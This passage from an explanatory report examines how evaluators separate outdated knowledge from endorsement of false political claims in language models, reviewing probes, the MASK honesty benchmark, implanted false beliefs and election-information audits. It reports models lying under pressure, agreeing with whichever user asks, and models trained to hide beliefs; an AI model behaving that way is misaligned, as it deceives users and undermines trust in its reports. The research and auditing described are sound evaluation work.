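Neither study tested a false political claim. A probe for changed facts should give a low score to a question about who won the 2020 US election, because the result was settled before the cutoff of every model in the study. The score should be low whether the model answers "Biden" or "Trump", so it could not show that a model had endorsed the false claim that Trump won.

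A probe for recall may not distinguish false, outdated and correct answers either. If a model has often read that Trump won in 2020, its false answer could come from a learned association, as when a model says Obama was born in Chicago. Outdated and correct names also come from learned associations. Based on evidence from Cheang and colleagues, all three could look like ordinary recall.

Lie detectors seem closer to the task, but they have trouble in situations unlike those they were trained on. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested existing lie-detection probes on a model told to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that true statements went against the instruction and false ones followed it. Many of the probes failed. A probe trained on every kind of example in the study did about as well on each kind as the best specialised probe, which suggests that broader training can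 help. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight linear probes on falsehoods from role-played characters and also reports failures. Role-play matters for political claims because a user can ask a model to speak as someone who believes that an election was stolen.

A direct test would need stale answers, endorsed falsehoods and correct answers on similar subjects. Researchers could train a probe on examples from some countries and test it on others, so that it could not succeed by recognising Trump's name. They would also have to include role-play and leading questions. Labelling the examples would be the hardest part, because researchers need some other method of establishing which answers are endorsed before they can train a probe to recognise endorsement.

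It is also unknown whether any of these results hold for current frontier models. The largest model in either study has about 9 billion weights, and Elbadry and colleagues say that larger models remain an open question. Outside researchers can probe open-weight models, but they need the developer's help to get activations from Claude or GPT-6. Current assistants also often reason and search before they answer. The activations at the start of the answer would then reflect the retrieved pages as well as stored knowledge, so a probe trained on short answers from memory might measure something different.

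## How can an evaluator tell stale knowledge from endorsement by questioning alone?

Without a reliable probe, an evaluator has to work from a model's answers. The evaluator has a stronger case for calling a claim a belief if the model repeats it when the question is reworded, draws conclusions from it, and keeps it when someone presents evidence against it.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, use the capital of France to illustrate how a model should draw conclusions from its beliefs. A model that believes the capital is Paris should also direct a traveller to Paris when asked the way to the capital. Indirect questions like this can reveal information that a model denies having. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained a model to assume that its user is a woman but to deny knowing the user's gender. The model said it had no such information when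 asked directly, but when asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it wrote "je suis allée", the form for a female speaker.

### Can a language model believe anything?

Philosophers disagree about whether language models can have beliefs. On one prominent view, a system has a belief if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it holds that belief and acts rationally. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether such predictions work. They used 500 cases each of patients who might have kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in the game Werewolf, and survey experiments with two possible outcomes. For each case, a model answered 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet.

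The researchers assumed that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers. The probability *p* of a "yes" decision then depends on *z* through

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α + β ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)),

where each prompt has its own α and β. They estimated *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models' answers were much less predictable.

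For capable models, "belief" therefore seems a useful summary of behaviour, at least in these fields. But none of the fields is political, and the inferred belief changed as a model reasoned about a case. An evaluator who attributes a belief to a model should state the prompt and settings that produced the answers.

Other evidence suggests that models can be pressured into abandoning even basic facts. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 on five facts, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Over 20 turns, the user applied pressure without offering any evidence about the fact, for example by appealing to friendship or arguing that a model cannot really know anything. Every model abandoned a fact in at least one conversation, although the newer ones often took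 longer to do so.

The study counted suspending judgement as giving way and required only one failure in five runs, so it doesn't show how often models yield. But if a model can abandon its answer about Madrid under pressure, an evaluator can't conclude from a retraction that the model never held the claim.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that there may be no definite answer to what a current model believes. An evaluator can avoid much of this dispute, because endorsement is a pattern of answers and does not require a human-like mind.

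### Comparing neutral answers with answers under pressure

Ren and colleagues built MASK to separate lying from being wrong. It contains 1,500 examples, each about a question with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement that would read better with a different figure. The researchers also ask about the fact three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the unpressured answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief and count a pressured answer that contradicts it as a lie. If the unpressured answers conflict, the researchers record no belief and no lie.

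Another language model interprets the answers, and its final labels matched human labels in 86.4% of 150 checked examples. Of the 30 models tested, Grok 2 lied in 63% of examples, GPT-4o in 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. Models trained with more computing power knew more of the facts but tended to lie more. These models are now old, and later scores vary widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of around 45% for most of the models it compares, and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b.

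MASK counts a wrong answer as honest if the model gives it both with and without pressure, so gpt-oss-120b's high score doesn't show that the model is a reliable source on who holds office. In June 2025, a model that named Scholz as Germany's chancellor both times would have been scored as honest but inaccurate, as would one that said both times that Trump won in 2020. MASK can therefore identify a model that says Biden won when not under pressure and writes otherwise for a partisan client, but it cannot separate a stale answer from an endorsed falsehood.

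Ren and colleagues also tried not to change the model's beliefs. They excluded phrases such as "new evidence suggests" and, where possible, used years covered by the training data, because a model could otherwise reasonably infer that the world had changed. These choices make sense in a test for lies, but they leave out the circumstances in which most stale answers arise.

Some answers that MASK counts as lies may be role-play. In one example, the model plays a secret service agent whom the US president questions about a security breach. Smith and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with fiction, including descriptions of the agent's posture and voice. When they asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often said an AI safety researcher.

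Telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always worked in MASK scenarios. But when a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers found it very difficult to get Gemini to give its real identity. They think the prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. In a political test, asking a model to speak as a campaign spokesman could lead it to role-play, while a system prompt that presents a Trump victory in 2020 as fact might change what the model treats as true for that conversation.

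### False beliefs that researchers implanted

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave models false beliefs and measured how deeply the models held them. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by each of three methods: a persuasive system prompt, direct edits to selected weights, and synthetic document finetuning. For each claim, the finetuning used 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

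One of the claims was a false election result. In August 2022, 59% of Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution, but the invented documents reported that it had passed by 52% to 48%. The researchers told both models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what they actually believed. The model with the persuasive system prompt returned to the true result, but the model trained on the documents repeated the false one. In a debate with another model that called the story inconsistent, it stood by the false result and cited high turnout in rural counties.

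The wider results were similar. Claims from a system prompt influenced practical tasks and indirect reasoning, but models often gave them up when challenged. Claims from the invented documents usually passed both kinds of test, unless they contradicted basic knowledge, such as the law of gravity. Direct weight edits seldom affected answers to related questions. Because a model that is merely following its prompt can draw conclusions from a false claim, an evaluator also needs to test whether the model keeps the claim when challenged.

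Another experiment separated pretending from belief by using scenarios in which a wrong answer would have caused real harm. In these scenarios, a model told to pretend that a claim was true abandoned it much more often, while the models trained on documents more often kept their claims, at least the plausible ones. An evaluator could use a similar scenario if a model seems to be playing a partisan character.

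Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to produce one model that would believe any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on documents about thousands of false claims, then tested it on new claims. On simple questions, the share of responses that followed the claim without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. The resulting beliefs were less resistant to challenge than those of models trained on a single claim. Sutradhar and Roger caution that, for claims about the model's own situation, behaviour alone cannot show whether the model believes them or is going along with what it was told.

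### A questioning procedure

Suppose one model names Scholz as the current chancellor of Germany, and another answers that Trump won the 2020 election. The evaluator should first repeat each question neutrally, in several wordings and in new conversations, with no political facts in the system prompt. Six further checks can then help find the cause of each answer.

The evaluator could include a date in the question, for example by asking who was Germany's chancellor as of July 2025. Hossain and colleagues found that a date often brings out the successor's name if the model has stored it. It can't supply a fact the model lacks. A model that names Merz could also be forecasting, because his party led the polls before the election. Asking which day the chancellor took office helps, since a forecast would rarely produce the correct date, 6 May.

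An evaluator can ask how recent the model's information is, but models often misstate their cutoff, so the evaluator should also ask about other events from the same weeks. Pope Leo XIV was elected two days after Merz became chancellor. If the model names Leo as pope and Scholz as chancellor, a temporal conflict becomes more likely than a knowledge gap, although the model may have learned only the more widely reported event.

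An evaluator can supply dated evidence, such as a news report of Merz's election. A model with a knowledge gap should be able to use the report but will know little beyond it. A model with a temporal conflict may add correct details of its own, such as that the Bundestag elected Merz only on the second ballot. Sutradhar and Roger found that their models were more likely to attribute a claim to the prompt if it concerned an event after the cutoff, so a reply that begins "According to the report" is a weak sign of a gap. A model that endorses the false claim about 2020 would probably dismiss the official count or explain it away.

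The evaluator can ask about a consequence of the claim. For Germany, the question might be which party leads the government, without mentioning the chancellor. For the American claim, it might be which sitting presidents have lost an election since 1990. The right answer is George H. W. Bush and Donald Trump. If the model leaves out Trump, the false claim affects more than its answer to one familiar question.

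An evaluator can ask the same question once as a user who mentions voting for Trump and once as a user who mentions voting for Biden. If the answer changes, the model is probably agreeing with whoever asks.

The evaluator can repeat the question with search off. If the false claim appears only with search on, the model probably took it from a web page. If the model answers "Scholz" only with search off, its stored knowledge is out of date and search corrects it.

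The table shows the answers to expect under each explanation. They are predictions, and real models will often fit a column only roughly.

| Check | Knowledge gap | Temporal conflict | Agreement with the user | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question, several wordings | Old name | Usually the old name | Right answer | False claim |
| As of a date after the change | Old name, a guess or "I don't know" | New name | Right answer | False claim |
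| Latest date of its information | Before the change | After the change | After the result | After the result |
| Dated evidence | New name, with only the report's details | New name, with correct details of its own | Whatever the document supports | False claim, with the evidence dismissed |
| Question about a consequence | Fits the old name | Usually fits the old name | Right answer | Fits the false claim |
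| Users with opposite politics | No difference | No difference | Follows each user | No difference |
| Search off | Old name | Usually the old name | Still follows each user | False claim |

No single check identifies endorsement. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge and one that endorses a falsehood can both give the same wrong answer however the question is worded, whoever asks it, and even when it is about the claim's consequences. The two cases differ mainly in how the model responds to evidence and in whether its information covers the event. Because the response to evidence is hard to interpret, the dates of the events a model gets wrong, across many questions, are another important clue.

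### Errors before and after the cutoff

An evaluator can sort changes of power by whether they happened before or after the model's cutoff, and by whether anyone has spread a prominent false claim about the result. The following error rates are invented, each for a set of 100 neutral questions asked with search off.

| | Before the cutoff, uncontested | Before the cutoff, falsely contested | After the cutoff, uncontested | After the cutoff, falsely contested |
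|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 5% | 70% | 72% |
| Model B | 4% | 38% | 70% | 85% |

Model A's knowledge looks stale. Its error rate jumps from about 4% to about 70% at the cutoff, and false claims make almost no difference before or after it. Its right answers after the cutoff could come from cases where the polls made the winner easy to predict.

Model B makes as many errors as Model A on uncontested changes, so there is no sign that its information is older. But among events before the cutoff, it errs on 38% of the falsely contested results and 4% of the others. Old information can't explain this difference, because the training data covers the period of both groups.

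After the cutoff, the difference shrinks to 15 points, but that does not mean the false claims have less influence. They can only spoil answers that would otherwise have been right, and few of those remain. If *u* is the error rate for uncontested changes and *c* is the chance that a false claim spoils an otherwise correct answer, the error rate for contested ones is

*u* + (1 − *u*)*c*.

Before the cutoff, 0.38 = 0.04 + 0.96 × *c*, so *c* is about 0.35. With the same *c*, the expected error rate after the cutoff is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.35, or about 81%. The observed 85% is within chance variation for 100 questions. For Model A, *c* before the cutoff is about 0.01.

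A model's errors about events after its cutoff are poor evidence of endorsement. Some of the claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted denied surprising events from after the model's cutoff, such as the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria. Even before the implanting, the model often sided with the false version when questioned, because it had no record of the events and found it more plausible that nothing had happened. Its answers therefore could not show whether it held a false belief or simply lacked the information.

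Model B's 38% doesn't establish endorsement either. The evaluator has to read the wrong answers first. If most are refusals, the cause may be a filter for political questions. If they name the person who falsely claimed victory, the evaluator can put those cases through the rest of the procedure, especially the questions about consequences and the questions from users with opposite politics.

The two groups of elections also need to have similar dates. If most of the falsely contested elections took place in the last few months before the stated cutoff, where training text is thin, and the uncontested ones took place years earlier, a model that was merely stale could produce Model B's pattern. An evaluator could reduce this risk by using the effective cutoff for politics and pairing each contested election with an uncontested one from about the same time.

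### Where the procedure can fail

Supplying evidence is the least reliable step, because models can accept what a document says whether it is right or wrong. Slocum and colleagues gave models with implanted false beliefs a simulated web search that returned a detailed account of the truth, and belief in the false claims fell substantially. But when the search returned an account supporting the false claim, the original model, without the implanted beliefs, often accepted it despite having learned the truth in training. For most kinds of claim, the true and false accounts shifted belief by about the same amount.

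A model that gives up a false claim after reading a document may only be deferring to the document. As a control, the evaluator can give the same model an equally detailed false report about an undisputed election, such as one saying that Armin Laschet won the 2021 German election and became chancellor. If the model accepts this report too, its acceptance of the true one is weak evidence of what it believed before.

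In the same experiments, documents from a simulated web search changed answers more than documents in the system prompt did, and far more than pointing out contradictions did. A model might therefore keep a false claim throughout an argument and drop it after one search, so the evaluator should report which kind of evidence failed to change the model's answer.

A stale model may also reject a true document that conflicts with its older information, as Gemini 3 did with articles from 2025. Rejecting a true report is therefore evidence of endorsement mainly when the event happened well before the cutoff, because the report should then match the model's training data. For later events, the evaluator could add a report of an unsurprising change, such as a scheduled handover after an undisputed election. A model that rejects this too probably rejects new documents in general.

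Falsely contested elections are also scarce. The US election of 2020 and the Brazilian one of 2022 are clear cases, but many other disputes involve real doubts about the count and do not belong in the test. An evaluator could reach 100 questions by asking about ten elections in ten wordings each, but the answers about one election would not be independent. Model B's 38 errors could all come from four elections, and a model might repeat one widely published falsehood about American politics without any general tendency to accept false claims of victory. The evaluator should therefore report a separate error rate for each election.

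Even fewer test cases are available from after a model's training cutoff. By early December 2026, a model whose training data ended in June has missed only five months of elections. Evaluators can find more cases by testing older models, but the results may not hold for current ones.

Researchers could check the procedure by running it on models in which they have implanted false beliefs. It should classify the model trained on the false Kansas result as endorsing that result, but not the model that received the same claim in its system prompt. An otherwise identical model trained without any text about the referendum could serve as the test case for a knowledge gap.

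Even then, the evaluator needs a way to confirm what each test model believes. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Some may have learned only to produce certain sentences. For their own 13 models, Cooney and colleagues read the reasoning the models wrote before answering and checked that the hidden belief carried over to new tasks. The first check works only if the model writes its belief down. The Kansas model is also an imperfect example of endorsement, because the invented documents may have replaced the true result in its stored knowledge.

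## What do existing tests and audits measure?

No published test seems to follow this whole procedure. Most research benchmarks ask a model for a single name and compare it with a list of known answers. Auditors put everyday questions to the chatbots people use and judge the whole reply. Most of the error rates that both report include invented answers, omissions or bad sources as well as outdated knowledge, though a reader could take them to measure outdated knowledge alone.

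### Where the early benchmarks put the date

Google researchers released TempLAMA in 2022. It consists of fill-in-the-blank sentences about facts such as which club a footballer plays for. Each sentence is tied to a year between 2010 and 2020, and the answers come from Wikidata. Because each sentence has a year, its answer doesn't go out of date, but the year also removes the main difficulty of an undated question such as "Who is the chancellor?"

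FreshQA, from 2023, has 600 questions in ordinary wording, some with a false premise. Its maintainers have to keep revising the answers. The score shows whether a reply was right, but it doesn't distinguish outdated answers from invented ones.

DyKnow (2024) checks models' replies against the current answer in Wikidata, looked up when the test is run. It sorts the replies into correct, outdated and irrelevant, much as Elbadry and colleagues later did. The rate of outdated replies measures staleness, but it counts knowledge gaps and temporal conflicts together.

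### EvolveBench

Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) built *EvolveBench*, which, unlike TempLAMA and DyKnow, includes questions that come with a text from the wrong period. They took lists of officeholders, company heads, athletes' teams and similar facts from Wikidata and updated them by hand to 31 December 2024. They asked 15 models ten kinds of question, each in three wordings, and counted only exact matches with the expected answer. The table shows nine of the ten kinds.

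| Kind of question | Example | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | US president on 11 July 2007 | 72% | 67% |
| A period | US president from January 2001 to January 2009 | 76% | 74% |
| A past date, with a text about the current holder | The 2007 question, with a text on Trump's 2024 victory | 57% | 61% |
| The end of 2024, with a text about a former holder | The current president, with a text on an earlier one | 62% | 60% |
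| A date before the office existed | US president in 1712 | 98% | 77% |
| A date in the far future | US president in 2050 | 99% | 79% |
| A period described by an event | Kobe Bryant's team while George W. Bush was president | 75% | 71% |
| The order of two past events | Which of two holders came first | 95% | 90% |
| A number of days later | The president 2,130 days after 11 July 2007 | 45% | 31% |

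None of these forms is the plain present-tense question. A model with a temporal conflict could do well on all of them, because a date tends to prompt the successor's name.

The questions about the end of 2024 most closely resemble a search that returns an old page. A model may answer them wrongly because the old text misled it or because it never learned of the newer holder. GPT-4o's training text, for example, ended more than a year before that date. Zhu and colleagues found that an outdated text lowered scores by 18% on average, while a text about a later holder lowered them by 48%. They concluded that models are better at spotting outdated texts. But models whose training ended before 2024 would have got many of the end-of-2024 questions wrong even without an outdated text, which left fewer right answers for the text to change.

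For the impossible dates, the only right answer is "Unknown". GPT-4o gave it almost every time, but Llama-3-8B gave it for only 2% of the dates in 2050. The benchmark has no category for dates that fall after the model's cutoff but have already passed for the user. Assistants face such dates in practice, and handling them is harder than declining to name the president of 2050.

The overall scores also don't show what kind of mistake a model makes. In a separate analysis of the questions about past dates, GPT-4o was wrong 28% of the time without any added text. About half of those wrong answers named someone who held the post at another time. The rest were irrelevant, although exact matching may have put some correct names with unusual spellings in that group. When given a text about the current holder, Phi-4 copied the name from the text in 78% of its answers. GPT-4o did so in 15%, which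 rose to 40% when the researchers removed the dates from the text.

An average score across different subjects is a poor measure of what a model knows about political offices. When the question gave a period, models averaged 80% on heads of state, 56% on companies, 43% on athletes and 26% on organisations. A benchmark with many questions about football coaches and few about presidents will make a model look much less informed about politics than it is.

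### Answering as of a past date

A model can also give an answer that is too new. A user might tell it to assume the date is January 2025 and ask who will be Germany's chancellor in June. A model trained on later text could answer "Merz" from memory while appearing to make a forecast. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) call this temporal leakage in *ExAnte*, a benchmark they presented at EACL, a European computational linguistics conference.

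One of its four tasks uses about 300 events from 2007 to 2022 that nobody could have predicted, such as disasters. The researchers first asked each model to date the events with no restriction, and kept only those it dated correctly. They then told the model to assume that the current date was before the event and asked again. The right response was to decline, so any correct date counted as leakage.

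| Model | Assumed date a week before the event | A year before | A week before, told not to use later information | A week before, after checking its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% | 12% | 38% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 28% | 27% | 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 86% | 98% | 20% |

These models date from 2024. The questions are in the past tense, which implies that the event has happened, while the assumed date implies that it hasn't. A model that gives the date may be following the question instead of the instruction. In the paper's printed example, the assumed date is 28 January 2012 and the question is when the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground. That happened on 13 January 2012, so giving the correct date would not be leakage. This may be a mistake only in the printed example.

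Another task gives a model a topic and a year and asks for facts from before that year. A fact counts as leaked if it is missing from the topic's Wikipedia page of that time but appears in the latest version. Leakage was 10–23%, but the procedure would also count old facts that editors added to the page years later.

Still, the results matter for tests that change the date in a prompt and ask who holds office. If a model names Merz when the prompt is dated January 2025, it may have registered the date but been unable to ignore what it learned from later data.

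The initial check is the most useful part of the design. Liu and colleagues confirm that the model has the newer fact before they interpret its answer, so they can rule out knowledge gaps. Hossain and colleagues do the same for stale answers. LLMLagBench instead uses wrong answers to find where a model's knowledge ends.

### When the answer key is out of date

A benchmark that asks undated questions needs current answers, and popular ones often don't have them. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SelfAware, a 2023 benchmark that lists China as the world's most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" is marked wrong.

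They selected the questions in five benchmarks whose answers can change and looked up the answers again in July 2025. For each question, let *y* be the answer in the key, *y*\* the current answer and *ŷ* the model's answer. They report three figures:

- the drift score, which is the share of questions with *y* ≠ *y*\*
- the misleading rate, which is the share with *ŷ* = *y*\* and *ŷ* ≠ *y*
- the alignment gap, which is the share with *ŷ* = *y*\* minus the share with *ŷ* = *y*.

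A benchmark with an outdated answer key can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a key from 2023 covers 100 offices, 30 of which have since changed hands. An older model names 90% of the 2023 holders, and a newer one names 90% of the current holders, with each model's errors spread evenly across changed and unchanged offices. The older model scores 90 on the key, although only 63 of its answers are still right. The newer model scores 63, although 90 of its answers are right. The drift score is 30%, and the newer model's misleading rate is 27%.

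| Benchmark | Released | Drift score | Misleading rate across eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | July 2017 | 37% | 9–20% |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 64% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 24% | 10–24% |
| TruthfulQA | May 2022 | 37% | 8–23% |
| SelfAware | July 2023 | 28% | 11–22% |

GPT-4o-mini had the highest misleading rate on four of the five benchmarks. In 70% of the 40 model-benchmark pairs, the model's answers agreed more with current facts than with the benchmark's answer key.

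The drift scores are probably too high. They cover only questions whose answers can change, and the current answers came from an automatic search. Reviewers found that about 10% of the answers they checked did not match the evidence, and such a mistake will often make a valid key look outdated. The 64% for BoolQ is especially hard to believe because its questions are yes/no, and even random answers would disagree with the key only about half the time. A benchmark's age doesn't explain the differences well, since Natural Questions has a lower score than two benchmarks that are three or four years newer.

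BoolQ also supplies a passage with each question. With the passage, Qwen2.5-7B's alignment gap fell from +2.7% to −12.2%, so its answers moved towards the old key. A benchmark with both old passages and old answers rewards a model for relying on outdated text, which leads to errors when a web search returns outdated pages.

Evaluators can avoid an outdated answer key by putting a date in each question, as in TempLAMA, or by looking up the answers on the day of the test, as in DyKnow. The second method is worth the extra work because it allows undated questions, and only those test what a model would tell an ordinary user.

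### Offices that the lists leave out

Looking up the answer in Wikidata works if the office has exactly one holder on every date. Lebanon had no president from the end of October 2022 until January 2025, when parliament elected Joseph Aoun. In 2024, a model that named the previous president, Michel Aoun, would have given a stale answer, but an answer key that lists only names has no entry for a vacant office. The handover checks that Hossain and colleagues used exclude this case. Separately, a program that accepts surnames alone could not tell the two Aouns apart.

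Rival claimants, such as Maduro and González in Venezuela, cause a similar problem. Wikidata can hold overlapping claims to an office, but a benchmark with one right name per date must list one claimant or omit the office. Zhu and colleagues also exclude periods that occurred more than once, such as "when Donald Trump was the president", which makes the questions clearer but leaves out returns to office.

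Benchmarks mostly test models' answers about orderly handovers of power. Their error rates are a poor guide to answers about contested offices, where evaluators have the most trouble telling whether an answer reflects old information or a political claim.

### The public broadcasters' audit

Auditors can include such cases because people read the replies. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published the audit that found assistants naming Scholz and Stoltenberg after they had left office. Journalists judged about 3,000 answers to questions about the news and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%.

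The 20% includes both invented details and outdated information. It is also a rate for whole answers across many news topics, so it doesn't mean assistants named the wrong officeholder one time in five.

The individual cases are more informative than the rate. Assistants also named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April 2025 and Leo XIV had succeeded him on 8 May. When the journalists collected the answers in late May and early June, Merz and Leo had been in office for only a few weeks, so a shortage of recent pages could perhaps explain the errors about them, although both changes were front-page news. A shortage can't explain the error about Rutte, who had led NATO for almost eight months. The audit did not repeat these questions with search off or with a date, so the cause remains unknown.

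### Voting information before the 2026 midterms

Several groups tested chatbots before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Most of their questions were about voting rules and candidates, not current officeholders, but facts about all three go out of date in the same way.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, is the only one of these groups known to have counted outdated and false answers separately. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 answers in June from six models with search available. They asked 15 ordinary questions and 5 leading questions based on false or misleading claims for each of ten states, each in both English and Spanish.

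An answer counted as outdated if it presented an earlier election's arrangements or a recently changed law as current. It counted as inaccurate if it contradicted the official information in some other way. In English, 6% of the ordinary answers were outdated, 6% were inaccurate and 16% were incomplete or unclear. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave outdated answers 20% of the time and produced about half of all the outdated answers in English.

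A typical outdated answer concerned Arizona's deadline for correcting a signature problem on a postal ballot after election day, which changed from five business days to five calendar days for 2026. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old deadline in at least one language. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that when nearly all models make the same mistake, the likely reason is that current pages are hard to find.

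Even with careful definitions, it can be unclear whether an answer is outdated or inaccurate. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave election day as 4 November 2026. The researchers count these answers as inaccurate because no election took place on that date. But election day in 2025 was 4 November, so the model may have combined the old day with the new year. If so, an old fact produced an answer that was never true, much as old information about Biden's presidency may have led gpt-oss-20b to invent a second term.

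A model can also leave out information it has, so an omission doesn't show that it lacked the fact. Utah asks for a four-digit identification number on postal ballots, but election officials can check the signature if the number is missing. When the researchers asked about the number directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, only 9 mentioned the number, and 4 of those explained the signature check.

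When asked leading questions, models rejected the false claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and agreed with it in 1% and 2%. Outdated answers were several times more common than agreement with a false claim, and DeepSeek had a high rate of outdated answers but not of agreement. This is some evidence that the two problems are separate.

The audit is weaker evidence about whether models endorse false claims. The researchers asked each question once, without following up, so they could not see whether a model would maintain a false claim when challenged or change its answer after several messages. They also chose well-known controversies, which journalists have often fact-checked. Five of the six models failed to reject a less clear-cut claim about collecting other people's ballots in North Carolina.

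### An error rate for "outdated or inaccurate" answers

Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a US non-profit, ran a much larger study. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers 151,872 answers from seven chatbots and AI search tools to questions about 63 close races. The questions came from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they resemble what people type.

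In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were "outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact". Errors in 5.9% of the answers could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline. On voting questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

The combined category makes sense for a voter, who misses the deadline either way, but it is less useful for a developer. If most of the 13.9% are last year's deadlines, better search might fix them, but it won't help much if the model misreads current pages.

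According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises a report by the US broadcaster NPR, OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, Microsoft and Meta responded with general statements, and SpaceX did not reply. NPR also ran its own test, in which four of five chatbots listed candidates to vote for, so not all the replies concern IFPG's error rates.

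### Three thousand voter guides

For the *Washington Post* article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write guides for addresses in every US county. They analysed more than 3,000 guides. In 48% of cases, the chatbot did not name the address's congressional district. When it did, the district was wrong 22% of the time.

The same results support a failure rate of 11%, 22% or 59%. About 11% of all guides named a wrong district (0.52 × 0.22), which is 22% of the guides that named any district. Another 48% named none, so only about 41% of all guides named the right district and 59% did not. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity had the fewest wrong districts mainly because they usually gave none.

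Some errors were stale. AI Mode placed an address in the wrong Maryland district and said Representative Steny Hoyer faced a Republican challenger there, although Hoyer had announced in January that he would retire. Other claims were never true. For example, ChatGPT reported a Senate race in Missouri, which had none in 2026. Some errors came from the web. ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district after citing a small website that made the same mistake and had much AI-generated content. The 22% figure counts wrong districts, whatever the cause.

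The companies responded in different ways:

- Amazon said it had found the cause of the errors and stopped its assistant, Alexa, from making voter guides.
- Microsoft said it was looking into the results.
- Google said its systems check claims against trusted data.
- OpenAI said it fixes problems when it learns of them, and that ChatGPT shows its sources so that people can check them.
- Anthropic said it had tested its models and strengthened their safeguards.
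- Perplexity declined to comment, and SpaceXAI did not respond.

OpenAI and Anthropic also pointed to partnerships with Democracy Works, which supplies official voting information. Schaul and Duncan note that the partnerships did not prevent significant errors. ISD tested earlier, in June, and cautions that its results may not fully reflect any improvement from them.

### Why the rates can't be compared

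Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, so an answer could fail even if all its facts were correct. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked to see the underlying data and said that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed.

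| Audit | When | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | May–June 2025 | News answers with a major accuracy problem | 20% |
| Forum AI, reported by Bloomberg | Published May 2026 | Election answers with a factual error | nearly 36% |
| ISD, by de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | English answers on voting that were outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| IFPG, reported by Gardner | October 2026 | Answers on voting that were outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
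| *Washington Post*, by Schaul and Duncan | Published October 2026 | Wrong districts, where the guide named one | 22% |

The drop from 20% in the EBU audit to 12% in ISD's does not show that chatbots improved. The EBU's journalists asked about the news in many countries, while ISD asked about US voting rules, which official websites explain.

ISD's 12% and IFPG's 13.9% seem to match better, possibly by coincidence. ISD chose states partly because their rules had recently changed, which makes outdated answers more likely. It reached five of its six models through programming interfaces, which may lack the safeguards of the public apps. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had products in both studies, and the tests were four months apart.

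The two audits also treat omissions differently. ISD marks an answer as incomplete if it leaves out something a voter needs, whereas a guide that names no district does not affect the *Washington Post*'s 22%. A cautious chatbot would therefore do worse in ISD's audit and better in the *Post*'s. Anthropic's election test, by contrast, measured how often Claude started a search.

A comparison within one audit is safer because every chatbot gets the same questions, but ISD asked each question only once and describes the differences it found between models as indicative. Auditors could also vary who appears to be asking. CyberScoop describes a study in six swing states by the States United Democracy Center, a non-profit, which collected nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search. Some of the accounts used for Google had a history of visiting websites that cast doubt on elections.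 If those accounts got different answers to the same questions, stale knowledge would be unlikely to explain the difference.

### The November results

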